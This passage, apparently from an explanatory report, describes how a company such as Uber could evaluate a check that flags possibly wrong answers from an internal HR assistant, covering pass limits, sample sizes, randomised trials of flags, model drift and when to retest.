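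At Uber, a new set of rules must meet fixed limits on three collections of examples: clear-cut cases, deliberate attacks and real traffic. The test excludes examples that prompted a change to the rules. Closely related conversations stay together so that near-copies of a question don't appear both in the test and outside it.

For the leave topic, the company could set a pass limit of 2% for the upper end of the 95% interval on the share of unflagged answers that are wrong. The sample of 300 would fail, because its interval reaches 2.9%. A sample of 1,000 with ten errors would pass, because its interval ends at 1.8%. The observed error rate is 1% in both cases, so the company has to choose the sample size along with the limit. Reading more answers until the interval happened to drop below 2% would make a false pass more likely.

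### Comparing employees with and without flags

An accurate flag is useless if employees ignore it, so the final test measures whether flags reduce wrong actions. The company randomly assigns employees to see flags or not, then compares how often each group makes mistakes such as sending a carry-over request to the wrong person, claiming an expense above the limit or removing an old phone too early. The people who judge the actions should not know which group an employee was in.

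Randomising employees is better than randomising individual answers because, through the implied truth effect, flags on some answers could change how an employee treats the answers in the comparison group. Even then, colleagues may pass warnings on to each other, which would make the groups look more alike. Randomising whole teams reduces that problem but requires more people.

Suppose 2% of answers lead to a wrong action without flags, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 1%. If every answer were independent, it would need about 2,300 answers per group. But one employee's actions tend to resemble each other. With ten questions per employee and a correlation of 0.05 between the same employee's outcomes, the company would need about 3,350 answers, or 335 employees, per group.

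If the group without flags then takes 67 wrong actions and the group with flags takes 34, the reduction is about 1 percentage point (95% interval roughly 0.3 to 1.7). Across 20,000 questions a month, that would prevent about 200 wrong actions, though the true number could range from about 60 to 340. The check would also produce about 1,900 false flags, or nine or ten for each wrong action prevented, so the company should also measure the time employees spend on flags, the extra questions they send to HR and the sound answers they reject.

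Surveys are a poor substitute for these measures. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review experiments on how people respond to AI errors. In one, people who searched with a language model found the experience more satisfying even when their decisions were less accurate. They distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, and find that nearly all the studies measured reliance but few measured doubt directly.

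That distinction would help explain a disappointing result. If employees see the flag but do not open the source, the warning may be too vague or checking may take too long. If they open the source and still act wrongly, the passage may be unclear or irrelevant. The company can record whether employees opened the source, changed the question or contacted HR. Blanchard and colleagues found only weak and mixed evidence for general warnings, while descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising. Adding a third group that sees only a general warning would test whether specific flags work better.

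A controlled exercise can show more quickly how to design the flags. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), researchers made an average of 30% of the AI answers wrong. They randomly gave participants the full document, the three most relevant passages or a model's explanation, then measured their accuracy and speed. The company could run a similar exercise with volunteers and fictional policies, but it should not plant errors in answers that employees will act on. The exercise cannot replace the comparison in real use, because participants meet many more errors than they normally would and come to expect them.

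The company should block flagged answers for both groups on topics where showing them would be too risky. The study's result would then apply only to the less risky topics.

### When to test again

The results apply to one version of the assistant and the check, with one set of documents. The company should test again when it changes the model, instructions, search system or cut-off score, adds a new topic, or replaces a major policy. Uber reviews its rules when an assistant gains new functions, users start asking different questions, or reviewers confirm errors. These events trigger an investigation but never change the live rules automatically.

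Hosted models can also change without notice. Claude Opus 4.7 apparently did in the citation tests, where its false-positive rate rose from 7.2% to 15.4% in four months. If the company ran the check every week on the same 500 sound answers, it would notice a change of that size, because false flags would rise from 36 to 77. The weekly test should also include errors from the silent run, so the company notices if the check stops catching them.

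The fixed set of test answers goes out of date. If the carry-over limit changes from five days to seven, an answer that was sound last month may now be wrong. The company should therefore record which version of the policy each answer relies on, so that it can relabel the answer when the policy changes.

A fixed set cannot reveal new kinds of questions or errors, so reviewers should also read a fresh random sample every month, including unflagged answers. Complaints and reviews of blocked answers cannot replace this sample, because employees rarely recognise an invented rule. At 100 unflagged answers a month, reviewers would read 1,200 in a year. The company can combine the months to estimate recall only if the assistant and the check stayed the same. After a major change, it needs a new silent run.
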